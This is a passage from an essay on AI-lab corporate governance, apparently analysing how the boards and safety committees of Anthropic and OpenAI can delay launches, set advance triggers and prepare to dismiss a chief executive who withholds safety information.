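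But the months before a listing are a good time to ask questions. American law can make directors personally liable for serious misstatements in a prospectus, but directors who investigated with reasonable care have a defence. They can therefore question executives closely without seeming to accuse anyone. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) revised the company's prospectus two days before trading began, so its directors had a reason to keep asking until then. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided to wait. The delay gives the SSC time to agree on its questions before a prospectus exists.

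Once a company is listed, investors react to a dismissal within minutes. The company must generally announce a chief executive's departure within four business days, which leaves little time to agree on an explanation. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), so they would still have a lot to lose if the share price fell soon afterwards. As they sell more shares and diversify their savings, a dismissal should threaten them less.

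New shareholders may also press the board for profits (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). They cannot remove the directors whom the trust elects, which by Fisman and colleagues' reasoning should make it easier for those directors to ignore a bad quarter or delay a profitable model.

### Why a delay is easier than a dismissal

A board can delay a release without proving that anyone lied. It can cite a missing test or a safeguard that does not work, and the chief executive can agree without admitting fault. The company does not need a new leader, and employees do not have to take sides. If the alarm turns out to be false, the board can let the release go ahead.

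A delay can also be set to end when specific conditions are met. Kolter told the Associated Press that the SSC can request delays "until certain mitigations are met" (Fortune, 2025). Executives who know the conditions can work on meeting them, and have less reason to fight the committee than they would under an open-ended halt.

OpenAI has already been through such delays. In June 2026 it postponed its GPT-5.6 models while US officials reviewed security risks, and it released them some weeks later, DW reported. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra, which it launched on September 3. Neither delay required a change of chief executive. But the first followed concerns from the government, and the SSC's role in the second is not public. They are therefore better evidence that the company can tolerate delays than that a committee can impose one against the executives' wishes. Kolter's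 testimony about two formal requests is more relevant to the committee's power.

Delaying a launch may send customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and a committee that delays every launch will lose support inside the company. A delay also leaves an executive who hid a result in charge of the next report. Delay is a good response to a missing fact, but if the same executive keeps withholding facts, the board will have to take action against that executive.

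### Triggers fixed in advance

A board can decide beforehand what will make it act. For example, it could adopt these rules:

- If a test report is two days late, the board's staff get the raw logs.
- If two executives contradict each other about a safety review, the board interviews the people who did the review within a week.
- If an executive makes a false written statement to the board, an outside lawyer investigates.
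- If a required result is still missing on the launch date, the release waits.

Rules like these mean that directors don't have to be the first to object. A director who asks for logs because a deadline has passed is not accusing anyone, and the chief executive knew the rule when he missed the deadline. The rules also restrain a board that feels pressure to do something. After an accident, directors can start the inquiry they promised instead of looking for somebody to dismiss.

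Judgement works better than rules for events that nobody foresaw. A rule written in early 2026 might have covered models that help make pathogens, but probably not agents leaving one another messages. Executives can also stay just short of a trigger, for instance by reporting results one day late every time. A board that acts only when a trigger is met would miss that pattern, though an attentive director could see it.

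The people who write a trigger may later weaken it. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026, Axios reported. A company may have good reasons to change such a promise, since early thresholds can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a trigger is more credible if the executives it applies to cannot change it alone. The safety board could require its consent for any change and publish the old and new versions together.

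The action threshold can help boards decide how to combine rules and judgement. A crude rule will cause some false alarms, which matter little if they lead to an unnecessary request for documents but a great deal if they lead to an unnecessary dismissal. It therefore makes sense to automate the steps that do little harm when mistaken and leave the more harmful ones to the directors. A short delay can also be automatic, as long as it ends when the missing result arrives.

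Part-time directors will stop reading alerts if 19 out of 20 turn out to be clerical errors, so the board should limit the number of triggers. It should review them each year and drop those that never lead to anything useful, while remembering that a trigger may produce no alerts because executives are obeying the rule behind it.

### What a board needs before it dismisses anyone

The 25% threshold applies only if a dismissal is certain to last. Suppose a correct dismissal gains 3 if it lasts and nothing if it doesn't, while a false alarm still loses 1. If 90% of dismissals last, a correct one gains 2.7 on average and the threshold rises only to 27%. If 10% last, the average gain is 0.3 and the threshold is 77%, about the probability that three independent tips gave in the earlier example. An unprepared board, whose dismissals are less likely to last, therefore needs much stronger evidence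 than a prepared one.

The successor has to be someone who will support the decision in public. OpenAI's directors chose Murati, who soon backed Altman's return. Asking her beforehand to defend the decision would have risked a leak, but a board can choose an emergency successor every year as part of ordinary planning. Everyone then knows who would take over if the chief executive fell ill or left, and the choice doesn't suggest that the board is planning a dismissal. Alexandridis and colleagues found that a new chief executive's management experience helped explain how much performance improved after a dismissal. A respected researcher who has never run a large organisation might reassure the staff at first but then struggle.

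The written record should include the executive's answer to each allegation as well as the evidence against him. A board that is worried about warning him early can first secure the logs and interview the main witnesses, then put the allegations to him shortly before the vote. He might have a good explanation, and if he does not, his supporters will find it harder to say that nobody asked him. Robertson and colleagues reported that Murati testified that OpenAI's board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

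The directors need a lawyer who works for them and not for the chief executive. In 2023, Jason Kwon, who headed OpenAI's legal department, could not easily have advised the board, because he was also the witness who could say what Altman had been told about GPT-4 Turbo. Outside counsel could check who may vote, which contracts a dismissal affects, and what the board can publish without exposing informants. The board should choose this lawyer before any dispute and control the budget for the lawyer's fees.

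The plan for staff and investors has to cover the first weekend after the vote, because OpenAI's board lost control during that weekend in 2023. Someone must call the main investors and suppliers of computing power as soon as the vote is over. Employees will want to know who is in charge, why the board acted, and whether their pay and share sales are safe. If the board cannot answer the last question, it should settle the terms with investors before acting or wait until a pending sale is complete, unless the danger is too urgent to allow a delay.

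At Anthropic, the plan may also have to cover a formal vote. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, its trustees would need to persuade enough employees before removing directors who supported a founder. A short, dated record that employees can check would help more than the trustees' assurance that they have good reasons.
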